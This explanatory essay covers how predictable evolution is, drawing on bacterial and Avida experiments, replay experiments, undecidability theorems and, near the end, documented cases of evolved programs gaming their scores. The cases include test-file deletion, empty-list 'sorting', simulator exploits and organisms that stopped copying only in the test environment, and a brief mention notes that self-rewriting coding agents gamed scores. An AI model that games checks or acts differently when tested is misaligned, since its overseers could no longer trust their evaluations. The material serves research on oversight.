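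Predicting each of the three quantities takes different knowledge. Someone who has seen other populations evolve in the same environment can forecast the average change. Information about the ancestor reduces the error due to history. The error due to chance remains unless the forecaster can repeat the run with the same random seed.

In the bacterial experiment, fitness on maltose differed greatly between the ancestors but soon converged. By contrast, final cell size, which was not under direct selection, depended strongly on initial size, as Ferguson (2024) notes when reviewing the work in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*.

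Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, applied the method to Avida. Programs that had evolved in one environment adapted quickly to another, though their history still affected their fitness. Adaptation was slower and history mattered more when the two environments were similar than when they were very different. Populations that had evolved few logic functions in the old environment could not acquire them in the new one, so their past performance would have helped a forecaster.

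### How much history is too much

Travisano and colleagues suggested that, given enough time, "the footprint of history might eventually become too deep" for even intense selection to hide. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski tested this idea by letting populations evolve for different lengths of time before moving them to a new environment.

In the first phase, ten populations evolved from a single ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. They continued for 500,000 updates, Avida's unit of time, or about 66,000 generations on average. The researchers took the most common program from each population at three points:

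- after 20,000 updates ("shallow" history), which Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, equates to about 3,000 generations;
- after 100,000 updates ("intermediate" history);
- after 500,000 updates ("deep" history).

This gave them 30 programs. In the second phase, each program founded ten populations in each of two new environments. These 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. The "overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the "orthogonal" environment rewarded only the new ones. To make the old and new functions about equally difficult, the researchers had ranked all 76 by difficulty and assigned them alternately to the two sets.

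They measured fitness, which was under strong selection, and genome length, which was not. During the first phase, fitness rose in all ten populations, but to very different levels. Genome length changed little and in no consistent direction. Seven populations ended with slightly longer genomes than the ancestor and three with shorter ones.

At the end of the second phase, the contributions compared as follows:

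| Trait and environment | After shallow history | After deep history |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, overlapping | Adaptation several times as large as history | History as large as adaptation, or slightly larger |
| Fitness, orthogonal | Adaptation largest, then chance, then history | Adaptation about the same as before and still larger than history |
| Genome length, overlapping | Chance and history similar, no significant adaptation | History larger and chance smaller than before, with slight adaptation |
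| Genome length, orthogonal | Chance slightly larger than history, no significant adaptation | History larger and chance smaller than before, no significant adaptation |

Results after intermediate history fell between the other two in 14 of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would put them there a third of the time.

In the orthogonal environment, fitness collapsed at first because the founders could perform few of the rewarded functions. Selection then favoured new functions so strongly that adaptation outweighed even deep history within a few thousand updates. In the overlapping environment, adaptation had still not outweighed deep history after 100,000 updates. The difference between the environments was in the same direction for all ten original populations, which would happen by chance in only about one in 500 such experiments.

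Part of the reason is that populations with a deep history started the overlapping environment with higher fitness. Because "adaptation" measures only improvement during the second phase, a population that starts fitter can score low without having lost its ability to evolve. The growth in history's contribution is more relevant to prediction. The founders had diverged more from one another, and those differences lasted because the new environment still rewarded their old functions. By analogy, differences between ancestors should last longer when an engineer adds new goals to an old score than when the engineer replaces the score.

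Strongly selected traits generally evolve more repeatably than weakly selected ones. Blount and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 51 laboratory evolution experiments, mostly with microbes. Separate populations often reached similar fitness, but they differed more in the traits behind that fitness and even more in their mutations. Populations with similar fitness in their usual environment often differed when researchers tested them in other environments.

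This suggests that an evolved agent's score will be among the easiest results to repeat. Behaviour that does not affect the score is more likely to vary from run to run, so similar scores are weak evidence that two agents will act alike in a new setting. These inferences come from genome length, cell size and microbial growth, none of which closely resembles the behaviour of a modern AI agent. But the reasoning applies to any trait that is not under selection, because chance can change it differently in each run and selection does not reverse those changes.

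### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

Bundy and colleagues restarted evolution from chosen points to see how populations would respond to new environments. A replay experiment also restarts evolution from saved points, but it keeps the original conditions and measures how often a particular outcome recurs. Blount and colleagues developed this design to explain an unexpected result in Lenski's long-term experiment.

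The broth in that experiment has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, a researcher noticed that one flask was unusually cloudy. Its bacteria had evolved the ability to eat citrate and had multiplied. None of the other 11 populations had done so after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

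There were two likely explanations. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the change easier. The lab had frozen living samples every 500 generations, so Blount could test these explanations by thawing samples from different dates and letting them evolve again. Old and recent samples should succeed equally often if the first explanation were correct, whereas recent samples should succeed more often if the second were.

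Blount spent most of three years on these replays and tested more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate eating evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria descended from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Bacteria from later samples also mutated to eat citrate at much higher rates than the original ancestor did.

Later work found much of the reason. The bacteria leak acetate as they eat glucose, and some in this population had gained mutations that made them good at eating the acetate. Cells process citrate through the same chemical pathway. A DNA duplication then switched on a gene for bringing citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. Without the last of the acetate mutations, taking in citrate would have harmed the bacteria.

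Competition within the population was also part of the explanation. Leon and colleagues found that citrate eating would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, any rare citrate eaters would have lost out to bacteria that were rapidly getting better at eating glucose. The chance that a trait will become established can therefore depend on what the rest of the population is doing.

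Dependence on the past also does not rule out repeatability. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a more recent study of starving bacteria, reports both in the same experiment. If most populations acquire a mutation that makes a second one useful, the second will recur in most populations even though it depends on the first.

### The five steps of a replay experiment

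Potentiation is the share of replays from a given point that reach a chosen outcome. If 20 of 50 replays from generation 300 produce the outcome, potentiation at generation 300 is 40 per cent. Researchers call an event that makes the outcome more likely "potentiating" and the event that produces it "actualizing". In the bacteria, the acetate mutations were potentiating and the DNA duplication was actualizing.

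Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, set out the method in five steps for people who use evolution to solve engineering problems:

1. **Choose an outcome and a run in which it occurred.** Rare outcomes are the most informative. If all 50 of 50 runs solve a problem, success was already close to certain at the start and there is little to explain.
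2. **Save the population at different times.** A complete copy is best. A single representative program takes less space, but it leaves out interactions with the rest of the population. If a fixed seed makes runs identical, the experimenter can do the original runs without saving anything, pick an interesting one, and repeat it with full records.
3. **Restart evolution many times from each saved point.** Each replay uses the original settings but a new random seed. It lasts only as long as the original run had left, so if that run took 1,000 generations, replays from generation 300 last 700.
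4. **Measure the result of each replay.** The percentage that reach the outcome is the potentiation at that point.
5. **Compare successive points.** A large change shows when something altered the odds. The experimenter can then look through the records for a cause.

Replays from a parent and its offspring may not be enough to find the cause. If the two programs differ by two mutations, these replays show only the combined effect. The experimenter can build two more programs, each with just one of the mutations, and replay evolution from those. Ferguson and Lalejini call these "engineered replays" because they start from a population that never existed in the original run. The same approach could test the effect of changing the score or the way parents are chosen.

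### Replaying the evolution of learning

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) applied the method to a behaviour. Their Avida organisms had to follow a path by moving forward, left or right in response to signals. The signals for left and right were random numbers that changed with each organism, so offspring could not inherit their meaning. But every path turned left before it turned right, so an organism could do well by remembering the first unfamiliar signal as "left" and treating the other as "right".

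Only 16 of 200 populations evolved and kept this form of learning. In 140, the most common organism relied on correcting its errors, for example by always turning the same way first and backing up when that was wrong.

The researchers chose four lineages that had evolved learning and ran about 50 replays from every 50th step. They then ran 50 from every step within the period in which potentiation had risen most. For a lineage of 1,000 steps and a period of 50, this takes about 3,500 replays, compared with 50,000 for replaying from every step. However, a rise and fall in potentiation between two widely spaced points can go unnoticed.

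In one lineage, potentiation (the probability that learning would evolve) stayed near 8 per cent for the first few hundred steps. It then rose from 20 per cent at step 400 to 44 per cent at step 450 and 84 per cent at step 500. Learning appeared at step 537. Some single mutations raised potentiation by 25 percentage points or more, but nothing obvious distinguished them from other mutations when they occurred. Ferguson and Lalejini cite a mutation that occurred 26 steps before learning appeared and reduced fitness but raised potentiation by 64 percentage points.

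Ferguson and Ofria replayed three of the shortest lineages that led to learning, plus the shortest one that had passed through error correction, to save computing time. They acknowledge that this choice could bias the results, and short lineages might well contain more sudden jumps than long ones. Ferguson later found potentiating mutations in every lineage examined in a larger study, which makes it less likely that the first four were unusual in having them.

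### When the odds change before the score

Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrate their five steps on a task with an explicit score. Programs had to label a whole number as "small" if below 1,000, "large" if above 2,000, and neither if in between. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training examples it labelled correctly. To count as a solution, it had to correctly label all 100, plus another 1,000 examples that had played no part in selection.

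The researchers evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for 200 generations. Only three populations found a solution, and 529 ended with a best score of exactly 75 per cent. They then replayed the three successful populations 100 times from every generation up to the solution.

In Population A, the best score rose from 48 to 75 per cent at generation 28, but the chance of eventually finding a solution, called potentiation, barely changed. At generation 39, potentiation jumped from 1 to 40 per cent while the best score stayed at 75 per cent. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, but the original population did not find the solution until 18 generations later, at generation 75.

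Population B's largest jump in potentiation, from 5 to 62 per cent, came with only a small rise in the best score, from 75 to 76 per cent. In Population C, the best score climbed to 99 per cent without a lasting rise in potentiation, which at times fell substantially. An event at generation 170 then made a solution likely, and one appeared almost at once.

A high score can therefore be a dead end, and a population whose score has stopped rising may have become much more likely to succeed. Similarly, in another of Lenski's bacterial populations, one lineage eventually displaced another that had been fitter at first. Blount and colleagues describe replays showing that the eventual winners were more likely to acquire highly beneficial mutations.

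The estimates are uncertain because each comes from a limited number of replays. With 100 replays, a measured potentiation of 40 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 50 per cent, which is precise enough to make the jump from 1 to 40 per cent convincing. Very low values are harder to measure. The three successes in 1,000 runs suggest a starting rate of about 0.3 per cent, and at that rate about three-quarters of batches of 100 replays would contain no successes.

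The replays show when the odds changed but not always why. In Populations B and C, the main lineage acquired two mutations at the critical time. In Population A it acquired none, and Ferguson and Lalejini did not determine what had changed. The important event may have happened elsewhere in the population.

### What replays require and when developers could use them

A developer who wants to replay the evolution of an AI agent needs saved populations, or a way to repeat the run exactly and save the populations the second time. A rule requiring developers to record which agent descended from which would make replays easier. The saved state must include everything that affects selection. If the agents had been interacting with live websites or human users, saving the agents would not be enough, because the developer could not return the websites or users to their earlier state.

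The outcome must be defined precisely enough for a program or a person to detect it in every replay. Ferguson and Ofria counted an organism as a learner only if, in each of 100 trials, it responded correctly to more than 90 per cent of the situations it met. "The agent becomes deceptive" would be too vague, but "the agent reports a test as passed when the log records a failure" could work. Even a precise test can mislead if agents behave differently when tested, as some Avida organisms evolved to do.

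Cost is likely to be the main obstacle. The number-labelling demonstration took more than 36,000 replays, which was feasible because the programs were tiny. If one full run of an evolving coding agent cost $10,000, running 50 replays from the start and 50 more from each 10% mark would cost about $2.75 million, even though later replays are shorter and cheaper. Ferguson and Lalejini expect replay experiments to be impractical when evolving even one population takes substantial computing power.

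Where replays are feasible, they are best suited to explaining surprises. If an agent evolves an unwanted behaviour, replays from the beginning can show whether it was a fluke or a likely result of the developer's setup. Replays from later points can narrow down when the behaviour became likely, and engineered replays can test whether a different score would have made it less common. It is still unknown whether the lessons from one population apply to others.

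Replays are much less useful for behaviour that has never appeared. If no replay from any point produces the behaviour, potentiation is zero at every point and there are no differences to compare. A high score does not solve this problem, because a population that scores better is not necessarily closer to the behaviour.

Ferguson and Lalejini also rule out using replays to guide a run in progress, because the replays would take longer than letting the run finish. This objection is decisive if the aim is to find a solution quickly, but matters less if it is to avoid harm. A developer could pause a population, let isolated copies of it evolve further with different seeds, and continue the real run only if the copies behaved acceptably. With Population A, the developer would have learned at generation 57 that a solution was almost certain to appear.

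The same approach gives weaker assurance about rare behaviour. If none of 100 copies shows a harmful behaviour, that behaviour could still plausibly occur in up to about 3 per cent of continuations. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 copies with no cases.

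## Proofs that some evolutionary outcomes cannot be predicted

That limit never reaches zero, however many copies the developer tests. To be certain that a behaviour will never appear, the developer would need a proof based on the rules of the system, not a sample of runs. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an Inherent Limit on the Predictability of Evolution* (Day, 2011) examines whether such proofs are always possible. Even if biologists knew exactly how a population changes from each generation to the next, there might be no general method for working out which populations will never arise.

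### A perfect model of influenza

As an example, Day asks whether the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic will ever cause another. If a model includes only a few strains, it has a finite number of possible states, because only a limited number of people can be infected at once. The model must therefore eventually settle into one state or repeat a cycle. A biologist can run it until that happens and check whether the 1918 strain caused another pandemic along the way.

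Real influenza has far more possible genomes. The smallest of its eight genome segments has about 800 letters, which allows 4<sup>800</sup> versions, roughly 10<sup>400</sup> times the number of atoms in the universe. Day represents evolution that may never settle by allowing infinitely many genomes. The biologist can still run the model, but it may never enter a cycle.

### Turning evolution into a function on whole numbers

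Day simplifies the problem by limiting the size of the population, letting genomes be any length, and making each generation depend only on the one before. A genome is a string of four letters, so it is possible to list every population that could exist and give each one a number. (Day's own scheme has a slip: it gives the genomes C and CA the same number. Listing genomes by length and then alphabetically avoids this, and the theorem does not depend on the choice.)

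If *E*(*n*) is the number of the population at step *n*, evolution becomes a function *G* that turns each number into the next:

*E*(*n* + 1) = *G*(*E*(*n*))

Day calls evolution open-ended if it never revisits a state. This is a much weaker requirement than continual innovation, since a program that only counts upwards meets it. With a complete theory, we could determine for every state whether evolution ever reaches it. The states it never reaches are the difficult ones, because running the model can only confirm that a state is reached.

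### Progressive evolution and the proof

Day calls evolution **progressive** if there is a computable way to renumber the states, with one number for each, so that the number rises at every step. "Computable" means that a computer could work out any state's new number in a finite time. Day proves that a complete theory exists if and only if evolution is progressive.

An invented example illustrates both halves of the proof. A population starts in state 4 and then moves to states 1, 6 and 3. It repeats this pattern forever, with 6 added each time, so the next four states are 10, 7, 12 and 9. It never reaches states 2, 5, 8 or 11.

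*If a complete theory exists, evolution is progressive.* To show this, we renumber the states, going through them in their old order. A state that evolution never reaches gets the next unused odd number, and a state that it reaches at step *i* gets the number 2*i*.

| Old number | Step at which evolution reaches it | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | never | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
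| 5 | never | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

The new numbering changes the population's path from 4, 1, 6, 3 to 2, 4, 6, 8, so it now rises at every step. Without the complete theory, nobody would know which states should get odd numbers.

*If evolution is progressive, a complete theory exists.* Suppose we want to find out whether evolution ever reaches state 5, whose new number is 3. We run the model, and in the new numbering the path begins 2, 4. The numbers never decrease along the path, so evolution has skipped state 5 and can never reach it. The same method works for every state.

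Progress in Day's theorem need not mean improvement. The rising quantity in the first half of the proof is twice the step number, and Day accepts that it may not match any recognisable trait. Day suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progressive evolution, which seems the better reading because the proof builds the rising quantity from the answers a forecaster wants. The theorem therefore offers no independent way to tell whether a particular system is progressive.

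A fitness score that never falls is not enough to settle whether a particular population will ever appear either, because it can stay level for a long time, as it did in Ferguson and Lalejini's number-labelling runs, while the population passes through any number of states. Day makes the same point about "free fitness", a quantity that never decreases in some models of evolution. A whole number that rose at every step would be enough. For example, if the total length of all the programs in a population always grew, a developer could rule out any particular population once the total had passed that population's length.

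### The link to the halting problem

The theorem matters because evolution need not always be progressive. Day shows this using ideas from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

A construction simpler than Day's shows the connection. Every possible program has a number, and the programs run in rounds. In round n, programs 1 to n each run from the start for n steps. Whenever a program stops for the first time, the system moves to the state with that program's number.

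This system never revisits a state, and its next state depends only on the current one. From state 12, for example, a computer can find the next state by repeating the whole procedure until program 12 stops, then continuing until another program stops for the first time. The system therefore meets Day's conditions. It reaches state 12 if and only if program 12 stops, so an algorithm that could decide which states it reaches would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

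Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what mathematicians can prove from a fixed set of axioms, follows in much the same way. Suppose some axioms led only to true statements and could prove, for every state, either that the system reaches it or that it does not. A computer could then check possible proofs one by one until it found the answer. This would again solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

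The construction involves no inheritance or competition, and Day does not show that influenza or any population of digital organisms behaves like this. But it is easy to imagine a digital organism that would, such as a program that has unlimited memory, is safe from being overwritten, and copies itself only after finishing some long calculation. Whether it ever has offspring is then a halting question. A similar question arises within selection in the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, where each genotype is a rule that grows a pattern, fitness is the time the pattern lasts, and patterns that never end score zero. While a pattern is still growing, an observer cannot tell just by watching whether it will eventually end and earn a high score or continue forever and score zero, so any practical version needs a cut-off.

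Undecidability also applies to the set of questions as a whole. Even if no single procedure works for all states, there may be a proof that a particular state never occurs. Day calls the influenza question "unanswerable" unless evolution is progressive, which is too strong for a question about one strain. Elsewhere in the paper, Day allows that a theory might answer questions about drug resistance even if evolution as a whole is not progressive.

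For random evolution, Day counts a state as reachable if it has any chance of occurring at some step, and proves a similar theorem for systems with a finite number of possible states at each step. But if mutation can turn any program into any other, every state is reachable. A developer would rather know whether a state's chance of occurring is above some threshold, such as one in a thousand. Day offers only a conjecture about that question.

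### When complexity has to keep growing

A simple counter qualifies as open-ended under Day's definition. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) uses a stricter definition, which requires complexity to keep growing, and concludes that systems that meet it must be undecidable.

The proofs require a measure of complexity that gives random noise a low value. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is unsuitable because it is greatest for random strings. One of the three measures used, sophistication, divides a short description of the object into a program that captures its structure and the data given to that program, and counts only the program's length. A million random bits take about a million bits to describe, but nearly all of that description is data, so their sophistication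 is low.

A system shows "strong" open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls far below them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply this definition to the moments at which a system is adapted, meaning that a short program can compute the environment from the system's state. In their example, an organism that must find food on a grid is adapted if a short program can compute the food's coordinates from the organism's genetic information.

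Their main result concerns systems that become adapted again and again, with strong open-ended evolution among the adapted states. No algorithm can calculate when these adaptations occur, and any algorithm can identify only a limited number of them. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program could calculate the time of the *i*th adaptation for every *i*.
2. A fixed program could then produce the *i*th adapted state from the number *i* alone.
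3. For many values of *i*, the digits have no pattern. The number is then pure data, so all the structure must be in the fixed program, which never gets longer.
4. Such values never run out, so complexity keeps falling back to a low level. This contradicts the assumption of strong open-ended evolution.

Strictly, complexity at these values can grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is too slow to affect the conclusion.

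Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can generate the sequence of adapted behaviours from the initial rules. This goes further than computational irreducibility, which means that no shortcut is much faster than running the process. The middle column of Rule 30 may be irreducible, but running the rule still gives its millionth cell. Any one state in the systems they study can be calculated the same way, but no algorithm can calculate which states are the adapted ones. Beckage et al. (2012) argue that irreducibility itself takes a different form in living systems than in physical ones, because of evolution and differences between individuals.

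Probably no ordinary program meets the conditions of these proofs. Their only example, based on work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is a search for programs that run as long as possible before stopping. Each step requires solving the halting problem, so no computer could run the search.

The definitions also appear to make strong open-ended evolution impossible if a computer can simulate both the system and its environment, and every adapted state counts. If a state is adapted, running every short program for longer and longer will eventually find one that reproduces the environment. Doing this for all steps in parallel would produce an endless list of adaptation times, which the result rules out. The theorem could still be correct, but it would not apply to any software.

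### Outlasting an isolated system

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* uses a different criterion, one that finite systems can meet. A row of *w* cells, each black or white, has 2<sup>*w*</sup> possible states. If the row follows a fixed rule in isolation, it must repeat a state within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps. This limit is called its Poincaré recurrence time, and for seven cells it is 128 steps.

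Adams and colleagues divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. The organism must meet two conditions:

- **Unbounded evolution:** its sequence of states or rules goes on for longer than the recurrence time without repeating.
- **Innovation:** no isolated system of the same size, following any one fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

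In the six-state example, the limit is six steps. One path is innovative but not unbounded, because it repeats after five steps. Another repeats after 13 steps and is both innovative and unbounded.

They tested three ways of changing the rule in organisms of three to seven cells, using the 256 simple rules that include Rule 30. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions, for the smallest and largest organisms:

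| What changes the organism's rule | Three cells | Seven cells |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state and rule, and the environment's state | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| The environment's state alone | 42.47 | 0.7 |
| Random changes | 7.42 | 0.00047 |

In the top row, the environment is the same size as the organism. Enlarging the environment to two and a half times the organism's size raised the seven-cell figure to 5.34 per cent. Adams and colleagues conclude that only a rule that depends partly on the organism's own state keeps producing open-ended evolution as systems grow. The evidence for this is thin, because with equal sizes the figure was 3.41 per cent for five cells but 0.03 per cent for six, and seven cells is still a tiny system.

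A system can meet the criterion and still be decidable. An organism and environment of seven cells each, with 256 possible rules for the organism, have about 4.2 million joint states. If nothing in the system is random, the pair must return to an earlier joint state within that many steps, and a computer can check them all. The organism looks unbounded only to an observer who leaves out the environment. An agent's size therefore does not limit how long it can keep changing if it interacts with something larger.

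### Random Boolean networks

In *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* (June 2026), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues tried to connect the undecidability results with something measurable. A random Boolean network is a set of nodes that are each on or off, wired together at random. Each node has a random table that determines its next state from its inputs. Biologists use these networks as simple models of genes that switch one another on and off.

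An ordinary network with fixed tables eventually falls into a single repeating cycle. The researchers wanted a score that would be low for this and low for pure noise, but high for a network that settles into one lasting pattern after another. For a run of *T* steps, they defined:

Ω(*T*) = (1 / *T*<sup>2</sup>) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *d*<sub>*j*</sub>*k*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *k*<sub>*j*</sub> is the length of the *j*th cycle and *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the time the network stays among states it has already visited before it reaches a new one. A run of 1,000 steps that includes 400 steps in a cycle of length 50 and 300 in a cycle of length 20 scores (400 × 50 + 300 × 20) / 1,000,000 = 0.026. The score depends heavily on the length of the run. A network stuck in one cycle of length 50 would score 0.05 over 1,000 steps, which is higher than the first network's score, but only 0.00005 over a million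 steps.

The researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each of a range of connectivities, from an average of 1.1 inputs per node to about 4.5, and ran each for a million steps. They compared ordinary networks with versions that had extra mechanisms:

- In networks whose nodes all updated together, occasionally switching between two complete sets of tables gave the highest scores at low to medium connectivity. At high connectivity, the best mechanism was "modal" gating, in which some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of certain other nodes are on.
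- When the wiring was more uneven and random groups of nodes updated at each step, the score for switching tables collapsed to zero. Modal gating still did best at high connectivity. Rules that tolerated contradictory signals, or that linked distant nodes, gave smaller gains in sparser networks.
- Flipping table entries at random scored poorly in both settings, and ordinary networks scored close to zero.

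Since random flips did badly, the results suggest that sustained novelty depends on how variation enters a system as well as how much there is. They are weaker evidence about undecidability. López-Díaz and colleagues call their mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", but every network has a finite number of states, and the extra mechanisms work by adding randomness. The researchers did not compare an undecidable system with a decidable one. Their networks also do not reproduce or undergo selection, and they chose the settings that gave each mechanism its best overall score. They describe Ω as a measure of recurring novelty over a limited period, and show that for any finite network Ω shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

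### Systems that are finite but enormous

Real computers have finite memory, so Day's questions are decidable in principle for any deterministic program that takes no outside input. Day anticipated this objection and proposed a stricter standard for finite systems, which requires an answer within a number of steps that does not depend on how many states the system has.

The difference appears in a series of ever larger systems that follow the same path but start repeating later and later. If the path reaches a given state at step 1,000, confirming this takes 1,000 steps in every system large enough to get that far. If the path never reaches the state, the only general way to confirm that is to wait for the system to repeat, which takes longer in each larger system. With a progressive numbering, the answer comes after the same number of steps however large the system is. Day sketches a proof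 that the theorem still holds under this standard, with the numbers rising until the system starts to repeat.

This only partly resolves the objection. Day is right that a finite system is not necessarily checkable, since Tierra's memory alone has about 10<sup>90,000</sup> possible states.

But the stricter standard describes a series of systems and doesn't limit how well someone can predict one particular machine. It also doesn't separate practical questions from impractical ones, because an answer that takes a trillion years still passes if it would take no longer in a larger system. The series is also artificial, because doubling Tierra's memory would not simply extend the same path. The reaper would start removing programs later, and a different population would evolve. Day's theorem does not estimate how much computing a particular question requires, which is what a developer needs to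 know.

### What a developer can still establish

The theorems do not apply to questions about a fixed number of steps, because a developer can answer those by running the program for that long. Including the generation number in the state would make any deterministic system progressive, since each state could then occur only at one known step. But asking whether a population *ever* appears would then mean asking about infinitely many states, one for each generation, and the original difficulty would return. Irreducibility matters more over fixed periods, because without a shortcut a forecast takes as much computation as the run. The forecast gives advance warning only if the test copy starts earlier or runs faster than the real system.

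Statistical forecasts are also unaffected, because the theorem applies only to predictions deduced from a model. Day distinguishes these from predictions based on past cases. Biologists expect bacteria to evolve resistance to a new drug, for example, because bacteria have done so many times before. Pence notes in *Randomness, Chaos, and the Predictability of Evolution* that geneticists sometimes make extremely accurate predictions of molecular change, despite the common view that randomness directs evolution. Repeatability measured in Avida supports the same kind of statistical forecast.

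Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that any truly autonomous agent must have some undecidable future behaviour. To prove this, Azadi takes an agent that can store information, generate its own actions, and read from and write to its environment, and programs it to act as a universal computer with the environment as its memory. This shows that some such agents are undecidable, but not that all are. Developers can also choose to build systems that are easier to check. Azadi points out that for a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, a computer can decide whether one state leads to another in time proportional to at most the square of the number of states. For a controller with 1,000 states, that is around a million operations.

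For larger systems, a developer can try to prove that no permitted step breaks a particular rule. If the starting population obeys the rule and no step can break it, every later population will obey it too. The developer does not need to know how the population will evolve. Tierra's limit on where programs can write is such a rule. If the simulator works correctly, no program will ever overwrite a living neighbour. But the rule did not stop parasites from running their neighbours' code.

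## Evolved programs that passed a test without doing what was wanted

A score can leave a loophole, as Tierra's limit on writing did. Selection favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designer never thought to exclude.

Researchers in digital evolution had shared stories about such programs for years, mostly in conversation. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic collected these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first posted in 2018. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 accounts, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The researchers behind the chosen accounts became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. Few had appeared in journals, because papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, and researchers see a loophole that ruins a run as a nuisance rather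 than a result.

### Bodies that fell instead of walking

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, published in 1994, are blocks connected by joints, with a small network that drives the joints. Body and network evolve together. Sims hoped to evolve creatures that travelled over land using limbs or snake-like movement, so he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, tall, stiff creatures evolved that scored well by toppling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving.

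Simple arithmetic suggests why evolution favoured tall bodies that fell over. If a rigid pole ten metres tall falls without its foot slipping, its middle moves five metres horizontally, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Any mutation that lengthens the body therefore raises the score immediately, whereas walking needs several parts and a network that moves them in the right order. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he mentions a set of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

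Closing one loophole can open another, as Peter Krcah found when evolving creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures that evolved were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so that a tower would gain nothing from its height. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

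Evolved software can also pass tests without doing what was wanted. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to the whole population. Coding agents that rewrite themselves have since gamed their scores too.

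### Faults in the simulator

Even a sensible score can be misleading if the simulator has a fault. When Sims evolved swimmers, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each small time step. This is accurate enough for slow movement, but in fast movement the errors can add energy.

The effect is easy to calculate for an ideal spring. If one full swing takes *N* time steps, Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (2π/*N*)<sup>2</sup> at every step. With 1,000 steps per swing, the spring's energy grows by about 4 per cent each swing, and with ten steps it grows about 28-fold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than springs, but a body that moved quickly enough could gain energy from numerical error in the same way, and selection for speed then favoured twitching.

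Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Very small bodies evolved whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator corrected the error by pushing the cells out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers set a minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

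In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied such enormous force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, which earned a perfect score. Feldt discovered the fault because the solutions had appeared so quickly, and he went on to study how engineers could deliberately use evolution to find software faults.

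Some suspicious results, however, are correct. Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible, so the researchers tested every possible case, expecting to expose a bug. The solution was correct in all of them. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Such exhaustive testing is possible only when a problem has few enough cases.

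### Avida organisms that stopped copying in the test

Charles Ofria was studying how Avida populations cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can gain by performing rewarded tasks, which makes it copy faster, or by becoming more resistant to damage from mutations. Ofria wanted to study only this resistance, so he tried to block all improvements in copying speed.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the main population. Copying rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

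Ofria then noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, but in the main population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

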